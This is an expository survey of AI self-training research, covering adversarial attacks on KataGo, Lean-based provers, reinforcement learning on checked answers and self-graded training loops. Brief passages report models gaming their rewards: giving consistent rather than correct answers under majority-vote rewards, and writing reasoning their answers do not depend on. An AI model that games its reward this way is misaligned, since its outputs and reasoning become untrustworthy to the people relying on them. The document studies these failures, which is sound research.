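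The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked mainly when KataGo didn't search, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker against a version of KataGo with that rule. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. These are its results against KataGo without the rule:

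| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best people when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helps, but it doesn't reliably correct the errors of a network that misjudges the positions the search reaches. KataGo typically forecast a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often corrected this forecast only one move before losing the ring of stones.

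The attacker loses to amateurs. Finding the weakness took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training, but a person can exploit it without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional unbeatable. Other people have since used the strategy against several other top programs.

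The rules correctly score these games as losses for KataGo, so this weakness isn't a blind spot in the scoring. Self-play almost never produced such games, so their results were missing from the training data. Ratings don't reflect the weakness either, because they come from games against opponents that don't play this way.

### How far the repairs worked

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only a little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. The attacker still used a form of the ring strategy.

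Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this repair and two others. After each one, they trained new attackers:

| Repair | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More training on known attack positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and a defender | 65,536 | 42% |
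| A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually winning over 95% of games when it had enough search. A separate attacker with less than 5% of the final defender's training won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The defenders thus learned to resist particular attacks much more easily than the general idea behind them. The variations look nearly alike to a person, and even novices can learn to defend against them.

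The transformer result makes it unlikely that the weakness comes from one type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an opponent that plays exactly like the program may never lead it into unfamiliar positions. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, but didn't test this. They also found an attack unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

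### Proofs as a game with a checker

Mathematical proof also has exact rules. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check completely. DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean, with proof steps in place of moves. To supply problems, a language model translated ordinary mathematics into about 80 million formal statements (Nature Asia, 2025). AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs of such statements, and the proofs that Lean accepted became training data for its network.

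The supply of problems matters because a prover has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. A game of Go always ends with a result, but a failed proof search doesn't show whether the statement is false or the search was too short. Searching for disproofs too lets the program learn from false statements. When AlphaProof can't solve a hard problem at first, it can also create variations that serve as easier steps and train on them until it can solve the original.

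Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Their score earned the equivalent of a silver medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the result took several days of computation, much longer than contestants get. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* and acknowledged difficulties with other kinds of hard problem.

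Many other provers now use Lean. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) cites Aristotle, whose developers put it at olympiad level, and Seed-Prover 1.5, whose developers claim it mastered undergraduate-level proofs by learning from experience. Several recent systems focus on the supply and difficulty of problems. Goedel-Prover-V2 generates training problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learns to split theorems into smaller goals, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) expands the stock of formal statements. MerLean-Prover runs a prover in a recursive loop. A strong score from such a system may reflect amplification at test time, so it isn't necessarily evidence that training against a checker keeps improving the model.

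### What a proof checker cannot judge

The rules of Go fully define the goal, but a formal statement may not capture the question a mathematician wants answered. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If a problem asks for the largest number with some property, and the translation claims only that some number has the property, a prover can prove the statement with any example. Other translation errors are harder to notice. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and if a translation's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them.

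Such errors do limited harm in training, because a model can still learn useful steps from a correct proof of the wrong statement. They matter much more when someone takes the proof as an answer to the original question. Keeping only the statements that get proved can also increase the share of errors. Suppose 90% of translations are faithful and the prover solves 10% of them, while the other 10% are unfaithful and accidentally easy, and the prover solves 60% of those. Then 40% of the proofs that Lean accepts are for the wrong statement.

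Researchers therefore study the translation step separately. *AutoformBench* (2026) is a benchmark for translating advanced mathematics into Lean, and *SemantEq* (2026) examines when two formal statements are equivalent, meaning each implies the other. If a trusted translation exists, a checker can verify that a new translation is equivalent to it. But any two provable statements imply each other, however different their meanings, so a useful test must also restrict how the implications are proved. Without a trusted translation, a person or a model has to compare the formal statement with the original wording, and no proof checker can catch a mistake in that comparison.

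## Language models trained on checked answers: new ability or better sampling

Developers who train language models on checked answers mostly compare the final number with a known answer or run a program on test cases, whereas a proof checker examines every step of a formal proof. Models trained with these simpler tests have become much better at solving maths and programming problems on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether these models can solve problems their teachers couldn't, or are just more reliable on problems their teachers sometimes solved.

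### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning before it answered each question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, trained the original model on it, and had the new model try the questions again. Questions the model never got right would have supplied no training data, so for those they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. Trained this way, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Trained on the answers alone, GPT-J scored 60% and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73%.

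*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes ReST-EM, which uses many samples instead of the hint. In each round, the current model writes dozens of solutions to every problem, an automatic check removes the wrong ones, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on the rest. On maths, Google's PaLM 2 models kept improving over several rounds and beat copies trained on human-written solutions. On programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the models worse.

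Both methods learn only from successes. RLVR also learns from failures, and it updates the model after every batch of problems. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times, and attempt i receives an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and sd is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

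In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples. The model's pass@1 on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, and its reasoning grew much longer. For R1, the version it released, DeepSeek combined reinforcement learning with a method much like STaR. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote several hundred thousand solutions that passed a check. DeepSeek trained the base model on these solutions, then resumed reinforcement learning.

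### Solutions found with a tool

Tools can improve the teacher's results in such a loop. A model that makes arithmetic slips can write a short program and run it in a code interpreter, and one that lacks a fact can look it up with a search engine. More attempts then pass the check, so more problems supply training data. The final answer still needs checking, because the interpreter may correctly carry out the wrong calculation. Developers can leave the tool calls in the solutions, which teaches the student to use the tool, or rewrite the solutions without them, so that the student has to solve problems without the tool.

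Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) measured how much remains when the tool is taken away. In *Toolformer*, GPT-J inserted calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict, then trained GPT-J on the text with those calls. These are its scores on three sets of maths word problems:

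| | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before training | 7.5% | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| After training, tools switched off | 14.8% | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| After training, tools available | 40.4% | 29.4% | 44.0% |

Between 5% and 22% of the improvement remained without the tools. GPT-J is a small, old model, and its training never required it to work without the calculator. A student trained on rewritten solutions might keep more of the improvement. The check was also weaker than in RLVR, because it tested whether a result helped to predict text rather than whether an answer was right.

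### When the base model gets more attempts

The main challenge to the idea that RLVR teaches new abilities came from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave RLVR models and the models they started from up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and compared pass@k. Estimating pass@k from only k attempts is noisy, so the standard method takes a larger number of attempts, n, counts the correct ones, c, and averages this quantity over the problems:

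1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. If two attempts out of ten are right, 78% of the possible sets of five contain at least one success. Using the observed success rate of 20% as q in 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ would give 67%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

When k equals n, the estimator loses its advantage because it scores each problem 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so each curve is noisiest at its right-hand end, where the base models take the lead.

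The maths experiments used base models from the Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with Llama-3.1-8B. Other experiments tested programming problems and maths problems with pictures. The RLVR models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, the largest base model solved about nine percentage points more of the Minerva maths benchmark than its RLVR version did.

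In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

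Most of the gain on test problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss of coverage came later. The early loss also depended on the algorithm. Of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, three produced models whose pass@256 on the test problems equaled or slightly exceeded the base model's. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, all six slightly exceeded it. So RLVR doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but none of the six algorithms widened it by much. The trained models also left much of the base model's coverage unused, since the base model could solve about 69% of the test problems within 256 attempts and no trained model solved more than about 28% in one.

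Yue and colleagues also found that the base model solved nearly every problem the RLVR model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the RLVR model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RLVR model solved one that the base model missed but failed on four that the base model solved.

By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every k. R1 is a much stronger model, so its reasoning gives the student information from outside its own training loop. The researchers suggest that RLVR is more restricted than AlphaGo Zero's training because language has vastly more possible moves than Go. A model can explore that space only by following habits from pretraining, and attempts that depart far from them are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

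### What a large k measures

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right answer to a given problem at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model with more varied wrong answers will hit the right number by luck more often. Since RLVR usually makes answers less varied, lucky guesses could account for part of the base models' lead.

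Lucky guesses probably don't fully explain why the base models overtook the RLVR models. The base models also did so on programming problems, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 solved problems had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the RLVR model. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could guess, the base model had sound solutions to five hard problems and the RLVR model to four. The reasoning was mostly sound, but a difference of one problem doesn't show which model can solve more.

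A second difficulty would remain even if models could not reach correct answers by guessing. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so with enough attempts the base model would in principle produce any solution that fits within its output limit. Saying that the base model can solve a problem is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts, and the choice of 256 or 1,024 is arbitrary.

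Common sampling settings can also make rare tokens impossible to sample. Yue and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability at each step. If RLVR concentrates probability on a few tokens, more of the others fall below that cut-off. To test whether this explained the RLVR model's lower coverage, the researchers raised its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

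### Longer and broader training

Nvidia's ProRL paper argues that earlier experiments were too short and focused on subjects the base models already knew well. It reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained for thousands of steps on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

A larger test found more losses than gains. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four ProRL authors, gave ProRL's models and their base model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of about 3,400 questions in *The Invisible Leash?*. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model missed, but missed 175 that the base model solved. When success is rare, some questions will be solved by only one of the models by chance, but chance would produce about as many gains as losses, and this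 imbalance is much too large for that. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, had 16 gains and 23 losses, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The gains give ProRL's developers some support, since 39 of the 48 were outside maths, but the larger effect was on reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, pass@1 was 96% for the first ProRL model and 12% for the base model, though both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. Wu and colleagues report that the base model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 in 8,192 attempts, while ProRL solved 83.3%. Blind guessing would score 99.97% with that many attempts, so these two figures are very weak evidence of mathematical ability.

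ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, resumed training from there with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16, and accuracy began to rise again. With few attempts, a correct but uncommon solution may not come up. A solution with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts, but only a 0.6% chance in 512. When training then makes the sampled successes more likely, it takes probability from everything else, including any correct solution that didn't appear.

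In a simulation with 10,000 correct options among 128,000, Liu and colleagues found that small samples made some correct options less likely, while very large samples made all of them more likely. Their mathematical argument covers one training step and a single-token choice, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for long solutions. The renewed gains show that a plateau can come from the training settings rather than a fixed limit of the base model. They are weaker evidence of new abilities, because accuracy can also rise when a model becomes more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

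### Hard problems built from easy steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that better sampling and new ability can be the same thing. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently, it solves the problem 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of the time. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the success rate rises to 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%. The model has only improved at steps it could already do some of the time, but it can now solve within a few attempts a problem it almost never solved before.

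To test this, they invented puzzles based on four algebraic systems, including one modelled on a Rubik's Cube, so that the models couldn't have seen them in pretraining. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Training on single steps enabled the models to solve some longer problems that they couldn't solve before. Accuracy on the longer problems also correlated closely with the product of the accuracies on their steps (0.69 to 0.96). However, some skills got worse as average accuracy rose, because training rewarded average accuracy.

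Whether this counts as a new ability again depends on the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues treat a model as incapable if its chance of success is below about 2.3%, the highest plausible rate after 128 failures in a row. But a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt would still have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 91% chance in 1,000. The difference matters more on longer problems. On a ten-step problem, the untrained model would need about 170,000 attempts on average, and the trained one about 35. The untrained model is not capable of solving such a problem in any practical sense, although its chance of success is above zero.

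Correct solutions to the newly solvable problems could become training data for the next round. But the calculation assumes that the model sometimes gets every step right and can already identify which steps to combine.

### A curriculum with some outside help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tackle the problems that GRPO can't learn from because every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they gave the student model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those just within or just beyond its reach. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to about 20 of these. The student was trained to imitate the solutions, then trained with GRPO on a range of problems matched to its current ability.

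They tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The five base models had together left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of those. But the trained models also missed 38 problems that the base models had solved, so the total fell by 188, to 350. The net drop of 188 is a fairer measure than the 226 newly solved problems, because a base model given another 256 attempts would also solve some of the problems it had missed.

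The test may have understated the base models' ability. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the base models, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts, which is worse than blind guessing. DeepSeek reported 86% for the same model with a single attempt. A tight limit on answer length could explain the difference. If so, some of the apparent new ability may have been learning to finish within the limit. The effects of ordinary RLVR also varied widely between models. It tripled Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025, from 12.2% to 36.7%, but halved Llama's, from 20% to 10%.

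Even if the gains are real, this isn't pure self-training, because the check and the teacher's solutions both bring in outside information. The comparison with ordinary RLVR also doesn't separate the effect of the solutions from that of the curriculum. Still, sixty or so worked examples is very few compared with the hundreds of thousands that distillation often uses, so a loop may need only occasional help from a stronger teacher to get past problems the model always fails.

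### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Scores alone don't show what RLVR changed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, changed how a base model wrote its answers and measured how much of the trained model's advantage each change reproduced. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, attempting each problem 16 times. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

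The first test sharpened the base model without training it, by sampling whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. If RLVR only made likely answers more likely, this should have reproduced much of the gain. It helped a little on MATH500 but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. The sampling method may partly explain the weak results, since it raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%.

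The next experiment combined the two models into a hybrid. At each position, both models received the text so far. If they agreed on the most likely next token, the base model sampled as usual. If they disagreed, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, yet the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

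| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own likeliest token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.5% | 20.8% |

The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and this first word alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Starting that way presumably leads the base model towards a more careful style that it had already learned, which fits the view that RLVR mostly brings out existing abilities. The later word choices contributed more, and no fixed rule reproduced them. For example, the trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points more than halved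 its accuracy.

In the 38 successful responses that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, the trained model changed the text about 240 times per response, far more than the "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests. About three quarters of the changes affected ordinary words, and many only rephrased a sentence. Each change also became part of the text that the base model continued from. The hybrid's responses were nearly as long as the trained model's and almost twice as long as the base model's.

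With up to 256 attempts, the hybrid did better than the model it borrowed from. These results come from a separate, larger set of runs:

| | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@256 | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% | 19.8% | 68.3% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% | 28.3% | 66.8% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 67.5% | 27.2% | 72.5% |

The smaller trained model lost its whole lead over the base model by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid kept nearly all of the gain on one attempt without that loss. It led the smaller trained model by 6.1 points (interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (interval −0.3 to 10.7), though the lead over the base model may be due to chance. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, mostly the trained one, gave only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining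 them within a response.

Each method gets the same number of attempts, but the hybrid uses more computation because it runs both models for every token. Lucky guesses may also have helped the hybrid. In 16 attempts, the base model gave 9.4 different final answers per problem on average, the hybrid 8.8 and the trained model 8.0. More varied answers could explain some of the hybrid's lead over the trained model, but not a lead over the base model, whose answers varied even more.

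Zhang and colleagues' result weakens a common inference from pass@k, though they don't claim that RLVR created solutions the base model couldn't reach. A trained model may solve no more problems than its base model in 256 attempts because the benefit of learning useful choices can be canceled out by a loss of variety. The hybrid suggests that developers could keep the useful choices without losing as much variety, but no one has yet shown that a single trained model can do this.

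### Right answers without sound reasoning

A check on the final answer doesn't examine the reasoning that came before it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested what happens to that reasoning when they trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured two things:

- Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer. If its confidence in the answer hardly changed wherever they cut, the reasoning had made little difference.
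- Sufficiency is whether the reasoning is complete enough to stand alone. They removed the final answer from the reasoning and asked another model to work it out, once with the original question and once without it. Reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was close to zero on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. The reasoning model had apparently learned shortcuts and was still writing reasoning it didn't need.

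The models were small and the tasks were mostly short puzzles, so the result may not carry over to long competition problems. Unnecessary reasoning isn't necessarily wrong either, but it matters for self-training because loops like STaR train the next student on the reasoning as well as the answer. If the reasoning is vague or irrelevant, the student will learn to imitate it, and that reasoning will keep passing the check as long as the answers are correct. STaR's hints may make this more likely, because the model writes the hinted reasoning after being given the answer.

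Yu and colleagues improved both measures in two ways. One was to use a small number of good worked examples before RLVR. The other was to add both measures to the reward, which left accuracy about the same as with ordinary RLVR. The second method needs no expert examples, but part of its reward depends on another model's assessment of the reasoning, so it brings back a fallible judge that checking final answers was meant to avoid.

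## Language models that grade themselves

Training on checked answers requires known answers or test cases, which many tasks don't have. Developers have therefore tried training models on answers the models grade themselves. In theory, voting and self-checking can both produce a student that beats its teacher. Experiments have measured how much of the benefit of true labels self-grading can provide and how many rounds the improvement lasts.

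### Where the grade comes from

The simplest way for a model to grade itself is by majority vote. In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues had a model answer each question many times, then trained it on the solutions that agreed with the most common answer. Test-time reinforcement learning, introduced by Zuo and colleagues in 2025, instead rewards each attempt that matches the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right. Both methods still need questions from outside the model, as Sick, Hoyer and colleagues point out in *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026).

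Self-rewarding models, introduced in 2024, rate their own replies, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The method also works for requests with no single correct answer, such as writing a letter, where a vote among replies would be meaningless.

R-Zero (2025) generates the questions too. It pairs a Questioner, which writes problems, with a Solver, which answers each one several times. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* describes the rewards. If a share p of the Solver's answers agree with its most common answer, the Questioner earns

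1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when they all do. The Solver then trains on the questions with p close to one half, with its own majority answer as the answer key. This keeps the problems challenging, but it also selects the questions on which the vote is least reliable.

All three loops are closed, because no one outside the model tells it which answers are right.

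### Learning to agree

A reward for agreement can penalise correct answers. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, giving the same wrong answer five times and the right answer three times. GRPO with a majority reward gives each wrong attempt an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29. Training makes the wrong answer more common until all eight attempts agree. Every advantage is then zero, so the loop cannot reverse the mistake.

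A model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer could also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that majority voting can improve a model's answers, but it also warns that models can learn to give consistent answers instead of correct ones. The reward keeps rising whether or not the answers improve.

### Self-grading compared with true labels

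Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how close self-grading comes to training with true labels. They used puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. A program generates the puzzles, so every answer can be checked exactly, and adding people makes the puzzles harder.

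In the basic loop, the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each one 16 times. A solution counts as good if at least 60% of the verdicts are favourable and bad if at least 60% are unfavourable. Training then makes the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones. For comparison, other models received the same training with labels based on the true answers.

These are the results for Google's Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters. The first round always used puzzles with two or three people:

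| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Self-graded, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Self-graded, one round with feedback and revision | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Self-graded, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Self-graded, second round on 4–5 people | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
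| True labels, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| True labels, second round on 4–5 people | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of 8 to 13 percentage points, based on comparing every self-graded version with the 53.3% reached after two rounds of training on true labels. A fairer comparison gives a gap of 4 to 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two.

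Self-grading can still replace some of the labels. A self-graded first round followed by true labels on the harder puzzles also reached 53.3%. The best result in the opposite order was 48.0%.

The improvement over three rounds is less steady than it appears in the table, which gives only the best result from the several acceptance thresholds Qi and colleagues tried. The best second-round result was 43.3%. In the third round, one threshold gave 44.1%, but the other three gave between 40.4% and 42.6%. A developer without the true answers wouldn't know which threshold to choose.

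The gains also look like sharpening. Over the three rounds, pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 barely moved, from 78.0% to 78.8%.

### How good the judge has to be

The benefit of self-grading varied greatly between models. The next table compares one round of self-grading, using whichever version worked best, with one round of true labels:

| Model | Before training | Self-graded | True labels | Share of the true-label gain |
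|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

The 12-billion-parameter model criticised and revised its own solutions, and learned from cases where a rejected solution became an accepted one. It came within a point of the version trained on true labels. That version had no such revisions to learn from, so combining true labels with revisions might have worked better still. When the four-billion-parameter model revised 100 solutions once, it corrected 27 wrong ones but made 12 right ones wrong. For the smallest model, corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out.

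The judging was surprisingly poor. On a test with 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the four-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. At those rates, when a training pair contains one right and one wrong solution, the model ranks the right one higher about 60% of the time. This signal is weak, but over many pairs it can improve the model. The smallest model accepted 16 right solutions and 15 wrong ones, which gives a rate of 52%, barely better than chance.

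After one round, the four-billion-parameter model graded solutions much better, accepting 31 right ones and only 9 wrong ones. Further self-graded rounds added little, but using true labels in the third round raised its accuracy to 52.6%. The remaining errors may have been mostly ones the model could not detect.

On puzzles with six to eight people, training with true labels led to 28.2% accuracy after the second round, while self-grading led to 20.6%. This 7.6-point gap is slightly smaller than on the easier puzzles, but large for scores this low. No model trained on puzzles of this size, so any improvement had to carry over from easier ones. Eight people allow 256 possible combinations of knights and knaves, compared with eight for three people. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the model's judgements, which probably become more common as the puzzles get harder.

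In principle, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, since the judge only has to compare each statement with the proposed roles. Small models struggle even with this, just as Song and colleagues found that only the largest models could profit from checking Sudoku grids. Qi and colleagues compared judges of two sizes on 60 solutions per task, with several differently worded instructions:

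| Accuracy of the judge | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | 53–60% | 68–90% |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 81–89% | 90–94% |

On the puzzles, the wording of the instruction mattered about as much as model size. The higher scores on MATH are less impressive than they look. The smaller model solves about three quarters of such problems, so a judge that approved every answer would do fairly well.

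Self-grading on more varied problems, including proofs and science questions, helped much less. The four-billion-parameter model's score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but fell slightly on GSM8K. Doubling the training data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs lowered some scores.

### R-Zero over 15 rounds

Three rounds are too few to show whether a loop will eventually decline. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* reports a run of R-Zero that lasted 15, starting from the base version of Qwen3-4B. These results come from eight attempts at each of 500 MATH problems:

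| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4 and had fallen by a third by the end. Sharpening usually improves first attempts while reducing variety, but here both declined. However, the scoring may exaggerate the decline, because an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly. Strict scoring probably explains the low figures, since the paper elsewhere reports 68% on MATH for the untrained model. Some of the later fall could also reflect changes in how the model wrote its answers.

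The paper proposes a warning signal that needs no correct answers. After each round, a small language model with 160 million parameters trains on that round's questions and answers. The signal measures how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict:

Cₜ = L(Dₜ) − L(Dₜ₋₁)

Here L is the small model's average loss per token, after training on Dₜ₋₁. If the new text is as easy to predict as the old, the loop has probably stopped producing anything new. If the small model fitted the old data perfectly, the signal would equal

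D(Pₜ‖Pₜ₋₁) + H(Pₜ) − H(Pₜ₋₁)

where Pₜ is the distribution of the text in round t. The first term measures how much the text has changed, and the other two measure whether it has become more or less varied. The signal can therefore be zero when the text has changed but has also become more repetitive. It also has no connection to correctness, and a batch of novel nonsense would score well.

The rule stops training once the signal has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. In the R-Zero run, the signal reached zero in round 3 and stayed close to it, so the rule would have stopped training at about the peak. Reward variance, the randomness of the model's choices and two measures of how varied its wording was gave no clear warning.

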